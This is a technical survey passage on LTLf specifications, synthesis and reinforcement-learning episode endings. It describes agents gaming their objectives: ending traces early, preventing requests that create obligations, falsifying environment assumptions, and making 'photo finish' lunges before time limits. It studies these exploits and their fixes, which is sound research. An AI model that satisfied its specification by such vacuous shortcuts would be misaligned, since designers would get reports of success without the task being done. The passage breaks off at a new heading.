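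In a response requirement, the "eventually" applies only after a request, so an agent can avoid having to respond by ending the run before a request comes or by keeping one from coming. Bacchiani found learned policies that prevent the request. In a version of the Taxi benchmark, the agent had to pick up and drop off a passenger, and to revisit a maintenance location if it entered a maintenance-warning situation. Bacchiani trained agents with three kinds of reward: the ordinary task reward, a reward only for satisfying the formula, and that same reward with extra signals for progress towards satisfaction. All the agents learned the passenger task and avoided the warning, so they satisfied the maintenance clause without triggering it.

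The result on the FrozenLake grid with the *act* and *reset* squares was more informative because the reward affected it. Bacchiani measured how often a successful trace would still have satisfied the formula if visiting *reset* had been impossible. A trace passes this test only if the agent never visited *act*. With the reward for satisfaction alone, 44 of 50 trained policies scored higher on this measure than the average of comparable policies, and the average difference across all 50 was 0.237. With the progress signals, the trained policies scored 0.165 lower on average than comparable policies. The agents gained nothing by avoiding *act*, since an equally good route passed through both squares.

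These episodes had a fixed horizon, so no agent could avoid an obligation by ending its run early. The FrozenLake result comes from a single small grid, although it was repeated over many random seeds. It supports the claim that rewarding only the verdict can leave a learner indifferent between meeting an obligation and never incurring it. Ending the episode would give an agent another way to avoid incurring an obligation, even when it could not otherwise prevent the request that creates one.

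### Which prefix counts?

So far the agent has chosen where its trace ends. Other conventions change the probabilities a great deal. Aminof, Cooper and their co-authors study Markov decision processes that run forever, so they must specify which finite part of a run the formula applies to. One option is to fix a length L, but they prefer to leave the length open and compare two rules: the formula must hold on some prefix of the run, or on every prefix. The "some prefix" rule corresponds to an agent with a stop action, and the "every prefix" rule to an environment with one.

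Their example is a fair coin that starts on heads and is then flipped forever. The formula G heads holds on some prefix with probability 1, because the one-step prefix satisfies it. Its negation also holds on some prefix with probability 1, because tails will eventually come up. A formula and its negation can therefore both be certain under the "some prefix" rule. The probability that some prefix satisfies a formula and the probability that every prefix satisfies its negation do add up to 1. If the length were fixed at eleven steps, G heads would have a probability of 1 in 1,024.

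Applied to a warehouse robot that works all 50 steps, the conventions give these probabilities:

| Prefix that counts | G ¬zone | F delivered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the robot chooses | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Some prefix | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| All 50 steps | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Every prefix | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

*LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result that explains why the first two rows agree. The paper adds a terminating action to a Markov decision process, available in every state, that leads to a terminal state. The best achievable probability that some prefix satisfies the formula is the same with and without this action. One direction of the proof uses the rule from the start of this section, which is to follow the original policy until the trace satisfies the formula and then terminate. Counting an episode as a success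 when some prefix satisfies the formula is natural for the task Wells and colleagues have in mind, in which a robot builds an object and "can declare its execution complete after satisfying its goals", but it makes a bare safety requirement almost trivial, since the first step is usually enough to satisfy it.

Other work on planning makes similar choices. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024), about agents that sometimes take unintended actions, counts a formula as enforced if some prefix satisfies it. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) gives the agent a terminating action in every state. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) instead uses a fixed end. Its agent learns to follow instructions such as "always stay out of the lake" and receives a positive reward if it has not violated the instruction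 by the end of a very long episode. In a shorter episode, the agent would earn the same reward with less exposure to the lake.

Judging every prefix suits safety requirements such as G ¬zone, since all prefixes of a run satisfy G ¬zone if the longest one does. But it doesn't suit F delivered, which fails on the first prefix unless the parcel has arrived before the robot starts. A designer who wants both safety and delivery needs a different rule for each.

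Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, make this possible by writing the rule into the formula. Besides "some prefix" and "every prefix", their logic LTLf+ offers "infinitely many prefixes" and "all but finitely many prefixes", and a designer can combine the four freely. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, give a method for finding the strategy most likely to satisfy such a combination. The "infinitely many" rule fits response requirements. If G(request → F coffee) holds on infinitely many prefixes of an endless run, every request gets its coffee, because some prefix that satisfies the formula is long enough to include the request and must therefore also include the coffee.

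None of these rules stops the robot from retreating to a safe place. A robot that sits in the stairwell while the run continues satisfies G ¬zone on every prefix, including the first 50 steps. Fixing the prefix stops the robot from choosing when the evaluator judges it, but working is still no safer than sitting in the stairwell.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Many learning systems replace the true-or-false verdict with a number, called robustness, that measures how comfortably a trace satisfies a formula. The usual source is signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities such as speed or distance. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the standard recipe: "and" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, and "not" a change of sign. "Eventually" is then a maximum over the steps. "Always p" means "not eventually not p", so its robustness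 is

−max(−r₀, −r₁, …, −rₙ) = min(r₀, r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is the robustness of p at step i. The same idea works for the finite state sequences of reinforcement learning, for which *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) defines a truncated form of LTL with a robustness value.

A minimum can't rise when more numbers are added. The robot's score for staying out of the forbidden zone is its minimum distance from the zone so far. If its distances at four successive steps are 8, 5, 3 and 6 metres, the score is 8 after the first step, then 5, then 3, and it stays at 3 when the robot moves away again. Ending the episode after the first step would have kept the score at 8.

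Robustness scores can create a stronger incentive to end early than the true-or-false verdict does. A robot that can pass three metres from the zone with no risk of entering it gains nothing under the true-or-false formula by quitting. Its robustness still falls from 8 to 3 as it passes, so a learner that maximises robustness can score higher by stopping before it gets there. Adding "eventually delivered" counteracts this, because the joint score is the smaller of the two parts' scores and stays low until the robot delivers. After delivery, further steps can lower the joint score through the safety part, and they can raise it only if the delivery part is still the smaller one.

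Scoring a short trace for "always" by its minimum so far assumes that nothing worse would have followed. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) computes an interval for the robustness of an unfinished run, because the rest of the signal is unknown. For "always", the upper end of the interval is the minimum so far, and the lower end is the worst value the signal could still have taken. If the robot quits, no later step narrows the interval, and a designer who then uses the upper end as the reward treats the robot as if none of the skipped steps would have lowered its score.

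## What happens when a planner may choose where the trace ends?

In LTLf synthesis, an algorithm receives a formula and searches for a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. The strategy includes the decision to stop, so a planner can find an early-termination exploit without running an episode. Camacho and colleagues showed in 2018 that a common way of writing specifications can lead to such exploits.

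### A game with an extra move

Synthesis is a game between the agent and its environment. The designer divides the facts into those the environment sets, such as where a cat is, and those the agent sets, which are usually its actions. In each round the environment sets its facts, then the agent sets its own, and together they form the next label of the trace. A strategy specifies the agent's response to every possible history. In the version that Camacho and colleagues use, the agent also marks exactly one of its moves with *end*, and only the trace up to and including that move counts. The strategy wins if every trace it can produce satisfies the formula. A formula is realizable if some strategy wins.

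Earlier definitions had no *end* and required only that some prefix of each play satisfy the formula. The same formulas are realizable under both definitions. Camacho and colleagues prefer theirs because several prefixes may satisfy the formula, and *end* marks which one the agent has produced.

The standard algorithm first turns the formula into an automaton whose accepting states are those in which the trace so far satisfies the formula. It then works backwards from those states, as Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Property Synthesis* for a version in which the agent moves first. Starting with the set of accepting states, it repeatedly adds every state from which the agent has a move that leads into the set whatever the environment does, until there are none left to add. If the initial state is in the set, the agent wins by moving, in each round, to a state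 that the algorithm added earlier than the current one. At the first accepting state it reaches, the agent ends the play with a special action, *done*. So if the agent can force an accepting state after one step, the algorithm returns the strategy that stops there, even if stopping that early is pointless.

The environment in this game has no probabilities, so a guarantee must hold whatever the environment does. Where the warehouse robot previously had a 2% risk of entering the zone at each working step, the environment can now put it there at any working step. The robot therefore can't guarantee G ¬zone ∧ F delivered, although it could satisfy that formula with probability 0.82 in the probabilistic setting. A designer who wants to guarantee both conditions has to assume something about how the environment behaves.

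### The vacuum cleaner and the cat

Designers usually add an assumption by writing an implication, assumption → objective. The agent must then achieve the objective on every trace that satisfies the assumption, but need not achieve it on the others. Planning problems fit this form well. If the initial state and the effects of actions are as the designer described them, the agent must respect the preconditions of its actions and reach the goal.

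Camacho and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with a living room, a bedroom and a cat that is scared of the robot. The environment sets which rooms are clean and where the cat is, and the robot decides which room to vacuum. The objective has three parts:

- The robot vacuums a room only if the room is dirty and the cat is not in it.
- It never vacuums both rooms at once.
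- At some step both rooms are clean.

The assumption describes how the flat works:

- A clean room stays clean, and a room that the robot vacuums correctly is clean at the next step.
- A dirty room does not become clean unless the robot vacuums it.
- The cat is always in exactly one of the two rooms.

No strategy wins yet, because the cat may sit in a dirty room for ever. The designer therefore adds that the cat eventually leaves each room:

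F ¬catIn(bedroom) ∧ F ¬catIn(living room)

The obvious strategy is to vacuum the room without the cat, wait until the cat moves, and vacuum the other room. But the robot can also win by ending the run at its first move. On a one-step trace, "eventually" means "now". If the cat is in the bedroom or the living room, it never leaves that room on this trace, so the assumption is false. If the cat is in neither room, the assumption is also false, because it requires the cat to be in one of them. The implication is true in every case, even though both rooms may still be dirty.

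Ending early can help the robot here because the reach requirement is the cat's and is on the left of an implication. The formula α → φ means ¬α ∨ φ. Since α is "the cat eventually leaves the bedroom", ¬α is G catIn(bedroom), "the cat is always in the bedroom". This is a safety formula for the robot, and it is easier to satisfy on a shorter trace. Ending early does not help an agent satisfy a reach requirement of its own.

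Camacho and colleagues worked out which strategies win, without training an agent or running a robot. A planner that considers every strategy can return this one, and the backward algorithm would, because the automaton is in an accepting state after one step. A theorem about winning strategies cannot establish how readily an agent that learns by trial would find the same shortcut.

### Why the implication fails

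On infinite traces, a strategy achieves the objective φ under the assumption α exactly when it satisfies α → φ. Camacho and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that this equivalence fails on finite traces. In a small counterexample, the environment sets p and q, and the agent sets r.

- Assumption: ¬p ∧ F p (p is false now and true at some later step)
- Objective: F(q ∧ r)

The agent ought to have no chance. The environment can keep p false at the first step, make it true at the second, and never make q true, so the assumption holds and the objective fails whatever the agent does. Written as an implication, though, the specification is equivalent to

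p ∨ G ¬p ∨ F(q ∧ r)

and the agent wins by ending at the first step. If p is true there, the first part holds. If p is false there, it is false at every step of the trace, and G ¬p holds. The agent never needs q.

### Judging the assumption on the infinite trace

The repair, which Camacho and colleagues call constrained LTLf synthesis, separates the two formulas. The objective keeps its finite-trace meaning and applies to the trace that the agent ends. The assumption applies to the whole infinite play, including everything the environment does after the agent has stopped. The agent may now also play for ever without using *end*. A strategy wins if it meets two conditions:

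- The agent ends the trace on every infinite play that satisfies the assumption.
- Every trace that the agent ends satisfies the objective.

In the flat, the robot wins with the obvious strategy of ending the run once both rooms are clean. If the cat never moves, the robot waits for ever, which the rules allow because the assumption is then false. Stopping at the first move loses because the cat may still leave each room later, so the assumption can hold while the one-step trace with dirty rooms fails the objective.

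The repair does not change how the objective itself is judged. With an empty assumption, constrained synthesis is the same as ordinary LTLf synthesis (their Theorem 1), so the warehouse robot can still guarantee G ¬zone by taking the stairwell at once. When there is an assumption, the robot can no longer stop before the environment has had time to satisfy it.

An agent can also make an assumption false without stopping. Suppose the designer writes the effect of each action as "if the agent does this, that holds next", without adding that the agent must have been allowed to do it. The agent can then perform two actions with contradictory effects at the same step. No environment can produce both effects, so the assumption fails and the agent wins. The vacuum example prevents this by applying effects only to correctly executed actions. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014)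 addresses the same problem on infinite traces and gives designers a way to find the positions from which a system can force an assumption to fail. In its example with two robots, the second robot could not avoid getting stuck, which violated assumptions about what must keep happening.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for assumptions that the environment can satisfy on its own. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, define an assumption as a formula that the environment has a strategy to keep true whatever the agent does. They prove that, under this definition, an agent on infinite traces can achieve its goal under the assumption exactly when it can satisfy the implication from the assumption to the goal.

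The cat assumption passes this test on infinite traces, since the cat can always walk from room to room. The test is harder on finite traces. Aminof and colleagues let only the agent stop the play, and they require the environment to keep the formula true on every finite trace that could result. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) likewise requires the formula to hold on every finite prefix. The cat assumption fails this version of the test because the cat is always in one of the two rooms and cannot leave both within one step. A designer who applied the test would have noticed the problem before running the planner.

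### When the implication still works

If the assumption α is a safety formula, designers can keep the implication by replacing every strong next in α with a weak next, which gives α′. According to Theorem 4 of Camacho and colleagues, the constrained problem is realizable exactly when the ordinary LTLf formula α′ → φ is.

α′ can be false on a finite trace only if the environment has already permanently violated the assumption, so the agent cannot make α′ false by ending the trace. The proof converts strategies in both directions. If an agent would have ended the trace because the environment violated the assumption, it can instead continue forever, as constrained synthesis permits. In the other direction, an agent that would have continued forever can end the trace as soon as the violation is permanent.

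Their Example 2 keeps the strong next, and the exploit returns:

- Assumption: G(¬p ∨ X p) (once p is true, it stays true)
- Objective: ¬p ∧ r

The environment sets p and can make it true at the first step, so the constrained problem has no winning strategy. With the plain implication, the agent can win by setting r and ending the trace immediately. If p is false, the agent has achieved the objective. If p is true, the assumption is false, because the strong next requires a further step at which p holds and there is none. With a weak next, the assumption would still be true in that case, and the agent would lose.

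Weak next is the safer choice for "once p, always p", because this duty falls on the environment and the agent gains when the environment fails to meet it. Strong next is usually right for the agent's own duties to do something next. Assumptions about initial states and the effects of actions are safety formulas, so planners can encode them as implications without trouble as long as they use weak next. Switching to weak next doesn't fix the cat example or the counterexample to the implication, because both rely on "eventually" in the assumption, and the counterexample contains no next at all.

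### The price is waiting without a limit

If an ordinary LTLf formula is realizable, some strategy satisfies it within a fixed number of steps, at most the number of states in the automaton. A realizable constrained problem may have no such bound (Theorem 3). Suppose the assumption is F p and the objective is ¬r U (p ∧ r), so the agent must set r for the first time at a step where p is true. The agent can win by waiting until p is true, setting r at that step, and ending the trace. But no fixed number of steps B is always enough, because the environment can delay p until step B + 1 and still satisfy the assumption. The vacuum robot's problem has no bound either, because "eventually" doesn't give the cat a deadline.

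When an agent's episodes have a time limit, even a strategy that wins the constrained problem may still be waiting when time runs out. The designer can limit the wait again by replacing "eventually" with a deadline, but this is a stronger assumption, and the cat may break it.

Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) argue in *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* that assumptions need infinite traces because the agent may need an unbounded number of environment actions. In one of their test problems, the environment can request an increment to a binary counter in each round, the agent grants or ignores the request, and the goal is to set every bit to 1. The agent can assume that requests come infinitely often (G F add), but there is no bound on how long it may wait for one.

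Constrained synthesis has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTLf synthesis, doubly exponential time in the size of the formulas. In practice, the infinite part is slow to solve because general algorithms for infinite traces use automata that are much harder to handle. Zhu and colleagues avoid these automata for two simple kinds of assumption: that something happens infinitely often, or that it eventually becomes true and stays true. On 1,000 random formulas for each kind, their tools solved almost all cases within 1,000 seconds per formula. Strix, which won the 2019 synthesis competition for infinite traces, solved only a small fraction of them.

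*Finite-Trace and Generalized-Reactivity Specifications in Temporal Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to GR(1), a richer class of assumptions, and adds safety conditions for both players. Other researchers use only infinite traces. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) turns several agents' assumptions about each other's strategies into an implication, and nobody can falsify an assumption in that setting by cutting the trace short.

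### The fact "alive" and who controls it

To hand a finite-trace problem to a tool for infinite traces, a designer can use a translation that De Giacomo and Vardi published in 2013. It adds one fact, *alive*, which is true at every step of the finite trace and false for ever afterwards. The translated formula ignores whatever happens once *alive* is false. Duret-Lutz (2026), in *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL*, sets out the clauses, here in this report's notation with t(φ) for the translation of φ:

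| Finite-trace formula | Translation to infinite traces |
|---|---|
| X φ (strong next) | X(alive ∧ t(φ)) |
| Xw φ (weak next) | X(¬alive ∨ t(φ)) |
| F φ | F(alive ∧ t(φ)) |
| G φ | G(¬alive ∨ t(φ)) |
| φ U ψ | t(φ) U (alive ∧ t(ψ)) |

The full translation is t(φ) ∧ alive ∧ (alive U G ¬alive), so *alive* starts true and at some point becomes false permanently. "Always outside the zone" becomes G(¬alive ∨ ¬zone), so an agent that makes *alive* false can then enter the zone without violating the requirement. Because the translation preserves the formula's meaning, it also preserves the incentive to end early.

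The agent's task then depends on who sets *alive*. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) uses an equivalent variable called Tail, which the agent sets once the trace satisfies the formula. Zhu and colleagues also let the agent set *alive*. If the environment set it, the formula would have to hold on every prefix.

An agent that controls *alive* still can't use it to escape an assumption about the infinite trace, because that assumption does not mention *alive*. The cat's duty to leave each room continues after the robot has switched itself off. Camacho and colleagues reduce constrained synthesis to infinite traces along these lines, with *alive* and *end* both under the agent's control. Their central condition is

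(α ∨ F end) → φ′

where φ′ is the translated objective. The agent owes the objective if the assumption holds, and it also owes the objective if it ever ends the trace. Ending is thus never an excuse, even when the environment has misbehaved.

Wells and colleagues applied the same translation to Markov decision processes to find policies with the highest probability of satisfying an LTLf formula. Their direct method, which works with finite-trace automata, was faster than the translation.

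The software library Spot, which builds automata from temporal formulas, implements the translation as a command. Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* gives the example (a U b) ∧ F c, which becomes

alive ∧ (a U (alive ∧ b)) ∧ F(alive ∧ c) ∧ (alive U G ¬alive)

Spot turns this formula into an automaton for infinite traces. It then marks as accepting every state from which *alive* can become false, and deletes *alive*. The user can read the result as an automaton for finite traces. Users whose model already has a fact for "dead" can use "not dead" instead of *alive*.

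According to the tutorial, a 2014 paper that corrected a misprint in the original translation left out the requirement that *alive* be true at the start. Without it, *alive* can be false from the first step on, and G(¬alive ∨ ¬zone) holds for a robot that never starts. The tutorial also covers Spot, where X is the weak next and X[!] is the strong next. A designer who copies the door rule G(open → X close) into Spot from a text where X is strong therefore gets the weak version, which a planner can satisfy by ending the trace at the step where the door opens.

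Duret-Lutz has since revised the translation for the forthcoming Spot 2.16. It now produces formulas from a class that has faster algorithms, and the verdict on every finite trace is unchanged. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that Spot has also included, since version 2.15, a synthesis tool for agents that can't observe everything the environment does.

### Strategies that must stop

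Constrained synthesis allows the robot to wait for ever if the cat never moves. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues rule this out in *Synthesis with Mandatory Stop Actions*. On every play, their agent must eventually choose *stop* and then do nothing else for ever, while the environment continues to act.

Their main theorem is that such an agent cannot make use of any liveness assumption. Alpern and Schneider proved that every assumption splits into a safety part and a liveness part, and a stopping strategy achieves its goal under the full assumption exactly when it does so under the safety part alone. This is because the environment can always delay fulfilling the liveness part until the agent has stopped. In a shared kitchen where somebody eventually does the dishes, waiting for that person is not an acceptable plan, because the agent would not control when it could stop. By the same reasoning,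 the vacuum robot has no winning strategy under this rule. Stopping at once fails because the rooms are dirty, and waiting for the cat fails because the cat may take longer than the robot waits. The rule therefore excludes the sensible plan along with the exploit, but it also lets the algorithm do without the difficult automata for infinite traces.

De Giacomo and colleagues then add a safety goal that must always hold, even after the agent has stopped. In their example, a robot's goal is to escape from a shelter on Mars. Opening the airlock while the emergency core is off causes the air to run out two steps later. If only the steps up to the escape counted, the robot could open the airlock and leave, and the people inside would lose their air after its trace had ended. The shelter switches the core on from time to time, but perhaps too late. The acceptable plan is to open the airlock, activate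 the core and then escape.

To find such plans, the algorithm first computes the states in which the agent must not stop, because the environment could later violate the safety goal while the agent does nothing. It then searches for a way to finish the task without stopping in any of them. The agent therefore no longer benefits from ending the trace before a violation occurs. The warehouse robot can still avoid working, however, since staying in the stairwell never violates G ¬zone.

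Two papers from 2026 treat the choice of ending differently. In *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, Weinhuber and colleagues translate safety requirements on infinite traces into finite-trace formulas that must hold on every prefix, so the agent can't pick a favourable one. *Multi-Property Synthesis* lets the agent choose when to stop and also which goals to achieve. Given several goals that may conflict, the algorithm computes which sets of them the agent can guarantee together, and the agent stops when it has achieved the most desirable set. Safety goals are easy to achieve in this setting. If the warehouse robot can't guarantee a delivery, it can still secure "always outside the zone" with a single move into the stairwell, and a designer who counts achieved goals would credit it with one out of two.

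## How do reinforcement learning pipelines treat the end of an episode?

Unlike a planner, which works directly on the formula, a learning agent receives only observations, rewards, and a signal that the episode has ended. How much the agent gains by ending early depends on how the training software accounts for the steps that never took place, and on when in the episode the agent is rewarded for satisfying the formula.

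### Two kinds of ending

Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, is an open-source library that gives learning algorithms a standard interface to simulated environments. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of ending. A termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and usually means that it has succeeded or failed. A truncation happens when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. For the warehouse robot, stepping into the stairwell is a termination and the cut-off at step 50 is a truncation. Success and failure set the same termination flag, so the learner can distinguish finishing the job from falling down the stairs only if the designer rewards them differently.

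The distinction matters because many learning algorithms rely on estimates of future reward. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from that state onwards. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate for the state it has just left with a target, and moves the estimate towards it. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the target is

- r, if the step ended in a termination;
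- r + γv(s′), after any other step, including a truncated one.

Here v(s′) is the learner's estimate of the value of s′. Using this estimate in place of rewards the learner has not observed is called bootstrapping. After a termination there are no further rewards to estimate, so the target is just r.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent should drive for exactly that distance, even if its speed would send it into a wall just past the line. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but loses some time on the last lap.

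### What a wrong flag costs

Suppose the designer gives the warehouse robot a reward of −1 for every step in the forbidden zone and no other rewards. The robot enters the zone on 2% of its working steps, so each step costs 0.02 on average. With γ = 0.99 and no end to the shift, going on working is worth

−0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.02 / 0.01 = −2

If the time limit stops the robot at step 50 but the task could have continued, the correct target is r + 0.99 × (−2) = r − 1.98. If the software reports the time limit as a termination, the target is r, which is too high by 1.98.

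Only one step in fifty gets the wrong target, but the error spreads. Assume that the robot can't see the clock, so that all working steps look alike to it and share a single estimate v. On average, 49 steps in 50 bootstrap from v and one does not. The estimate then settles where

v = −0.02 + (49/50) × 0.99 × v

which gives v ≈ −0.67. A wrong flag on the last step of each episode has removed two thirds of the estimated cost of working.

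The opposite mistake is to report the stairwell as a truncation. The software adds an estimate for the state at the bottom of the stairs, and because no step starts from that state, experience never corrects the estimate. In a table of values initialized to zero, the entry stays at zero and the mistake does no harm. A neural network, however, may give the stairwell a value close to that of the warehouse floor next to it. If that value is −2, the estimated return for stepping into the stairwell is −1.98, when the actual return is 0. In a task with positive rewards, the same mistake would credit a crash with rewards that the crash had made impossible.

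When both flags are set correctly, the learner finds that working is worth −2 and the stairwell is worth 0. Handling the two endings properly therefore doesn't remove the incentive to quit when the remaining rewards are negative, and it may help the learner discover that quitting is better.

### Experiments with time limits

The standard benchmarks of the 2010s reported time limits to the learner as terminations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argued that the right treatment depends on the limit's purpose. A limit can be part of the task, as in a timed race, or just a way to restart the simulation often and give the learner more varied experience.

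If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state problem. In state A, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step, so that the episode ends before the first penalty. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than wait in A for the whole episode. An agent that does know still doesn't choose when the episode ends, but it benefits from the ending much as the robot in the stairwell does, because the steps that would have counted against it never take place.

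Something similar happened on Hopper, a benchmark in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and gave some of them the remaining time as an extra input. These agents learned to throw themselves forward just before the time limit, which gained them some distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". Across 19 simulated control tasks, the extra input improved PPO's performance and stability, most clearly when future rewards counted fully.

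If the limit is only a training device, the learner should bootstrap when it reaches the limit. The clearest comparison is a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, on which every move costs 1 and an episode lasts at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state:

- An agent that treated the time limit as a termination always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
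- An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed where it was.
- An agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the goal worth 50.

The second policy is best for a three-step task, the third is best for a task without a limit, and the first is not best for either.

On Hopper, an agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, after training on episodes of only a few hundred steps. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than standard PPO.

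In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) obtained similar results with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. Bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit helped most for the simulated bodies Ant and HalfCheetah, which reached the limit more easily than the others. Reda and colleagues say that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented, although it has a large effect on the policy.

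These experiments measured ordinary returns and used no temporal formulas. In their tasks, a competent agent could expect more reward after the limit, so treating the limit as a termination underestimated the future return. In the warehouse, the same mistake overestimates the future return because only penalties remain.

### The distinction in current software

Gymnasium separates the termination and truncation flags, which OpenAI Gym did not do clearly, but the learning code also has to use them correctly. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library of fast GPU routines that compute learning targets and related quantities. Training systems often store several episodes back to back in one row of memory, so the state stored after a truncated step is the first state of the next episode. Bootstrapping from that state would mix two unrelated episodes. The user therefore supplies a separate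 estimate for the state in which the truncated episode actually stopped. After a termination, the library uses zero. If the row runs out in the middle of an episode, the episode has not ended, and the library uses the estimate for the next state.

Zehnder points out that mistakes here often produce finite, plausible numbers and don't crash the program, so a test that looks only for invalid numbers will miss them. For example, one wrong setting at the edge of a row would make the program count the same estimate twice. Zehnder therefore checks every routine against a slow, independent version.

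Some fast training software still uses a single flag for both termination and truncation. PufferLib, a library for small agents and very fast simulators, passes its routine one "done" signal per step and can't supply an estimate for a truncated episode, so Zehnder couldn't include truncations in a speed comparison with it. If an environment sends that signal at the time limit, the limit counts as a termination and the error of 1.98 occurs again.

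### From a formula to a reward

To train an agent on G ¬zone ∧ F delivered, the designer has to turn the formula into rewards. Standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the rewards for this formula also depend on the past. A robot at the loading bay that has never entered the zone should get a reward if it has delivered its parcel and none if it hasn't, but the bay looks the same in both cases.

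Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, solve this by adding a summary of the past to the state. The summary is the current state of the formula's automaton. For G ¬zone ∧ F delivered, the automaton needs three states:

- no violation and no delivery so far;
- no violation, and a delivery (the accepting state);
- a violation, from which the automaton never leaves.

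They then form the product of the automaton and the environment. Each state of the product pairs an environment state, such as "at the loading bay", with an automaton state, such as "no violation, delivered". When the robot acts, the environment state changes according to the environment's dynamics, and the automaton state changes according to the new label. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the action, so standard algorithms apply. Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is equivalent to the original problem and that an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other. With several formulas, the product contains one automaton for each, and each formula can have its own reward.

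The construction tracks whether the trace so far satisfies the formula. It does not specify when the agent should receive the reward, and the incentive to end the episode early depends on that timing.

### When the formula pays

In the main version by Brafman and colleagues, the agent receives a formula's reward at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. Under a safety requirement such as G ¬zone, the robot therefore receives 1 for each step until it first enters the zone, and nothing afterwards. If it leaves through the stairwell, it loses the rewards for the remaining steps, so it does better to work.

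Brafman and colleagues also describe a version that rewards only complete traces. It gives the agent an extra action, *stop*, whose only effect is to make a new fact, *done*, true. No action is possible after that, and a formula gives its reward only if *done* is true. They observe that the best behaviour may change, because the agent no longer gets credit for formulas that it satisfied earlier but are false at the end. The agent also now chooses which step is last. For G ¬zone, the best policy is again to stop immediately.

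A third possibility is to pay once, when the trace first satisfies the formula. The three rules give the warehouse robot these expected totals, for a reward of 1, no discounting, and the first payment after the robot's first move:

| When the formula pays | G ¬zone, stairwell at first move | G ¬zone, works to the limit | Both requirements, ten steps and then stairwell | Both requirements, works to the limit |
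|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step where the trace satisfies it | 1 | 31.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Once, at the first such step | 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Only a reward given at the end of the episode reproduces the probabilities of satisfying the formula, but ending the episode early also helps most under this rule. Rewarding every step reverses the preference for ending early, but the total then measures how long the formula stayed true instead of the probability of satisfying it.

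Discounting gives the robot another reason to end the episode early when the reward for satisfying the formula comes at the end. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 50 has a discounted value of 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. Even with no risk of entering the zone, the robot would therefore get a higher return for G ¬zone by ending the episode at the first step.

A robot rewarded at every step can still gain by preventing requests, because G(request → F coffee) gives a reward at each step when no request is open.

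*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same product for an agent supervised by an outside system, the "restraining bolt". In its example, a robot serving drinks at a party must not give alcohol to minors, but only the bolt can detect people's ages. The bolt runs the automaton, gives the robot the automaton's current state, and adds rewards for satisfying the formula to the robot's ordinary ones.

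De Giacomo and colleagues let the formula use a fact, *Done*, which is true when the task has reached its final configuration, as at the end of a game. A designer can use it to give reward only at the end of the episode. Each new episode starts a new trace, so any obligation unmet at the end of one episode lapses, as it does at a hardware reset.

In their experiments, the training system starts a new episode when the automaton reaches a state that satisfies the formula, when it reaches a state from which satisfaction is impossible, or when the agent has taken the maximum number of actions. This suits the tasks they chose, which have a natural point of completion. In the video game Breakout, for example, the agent had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. But if a designer applied the first condition to G ¬zone alone, the system itself would end the episode after one safe step.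 The agent would get no practice in avoiding the zone, but its success rate would be close to perfect.

### Rewards for partial satisfaction

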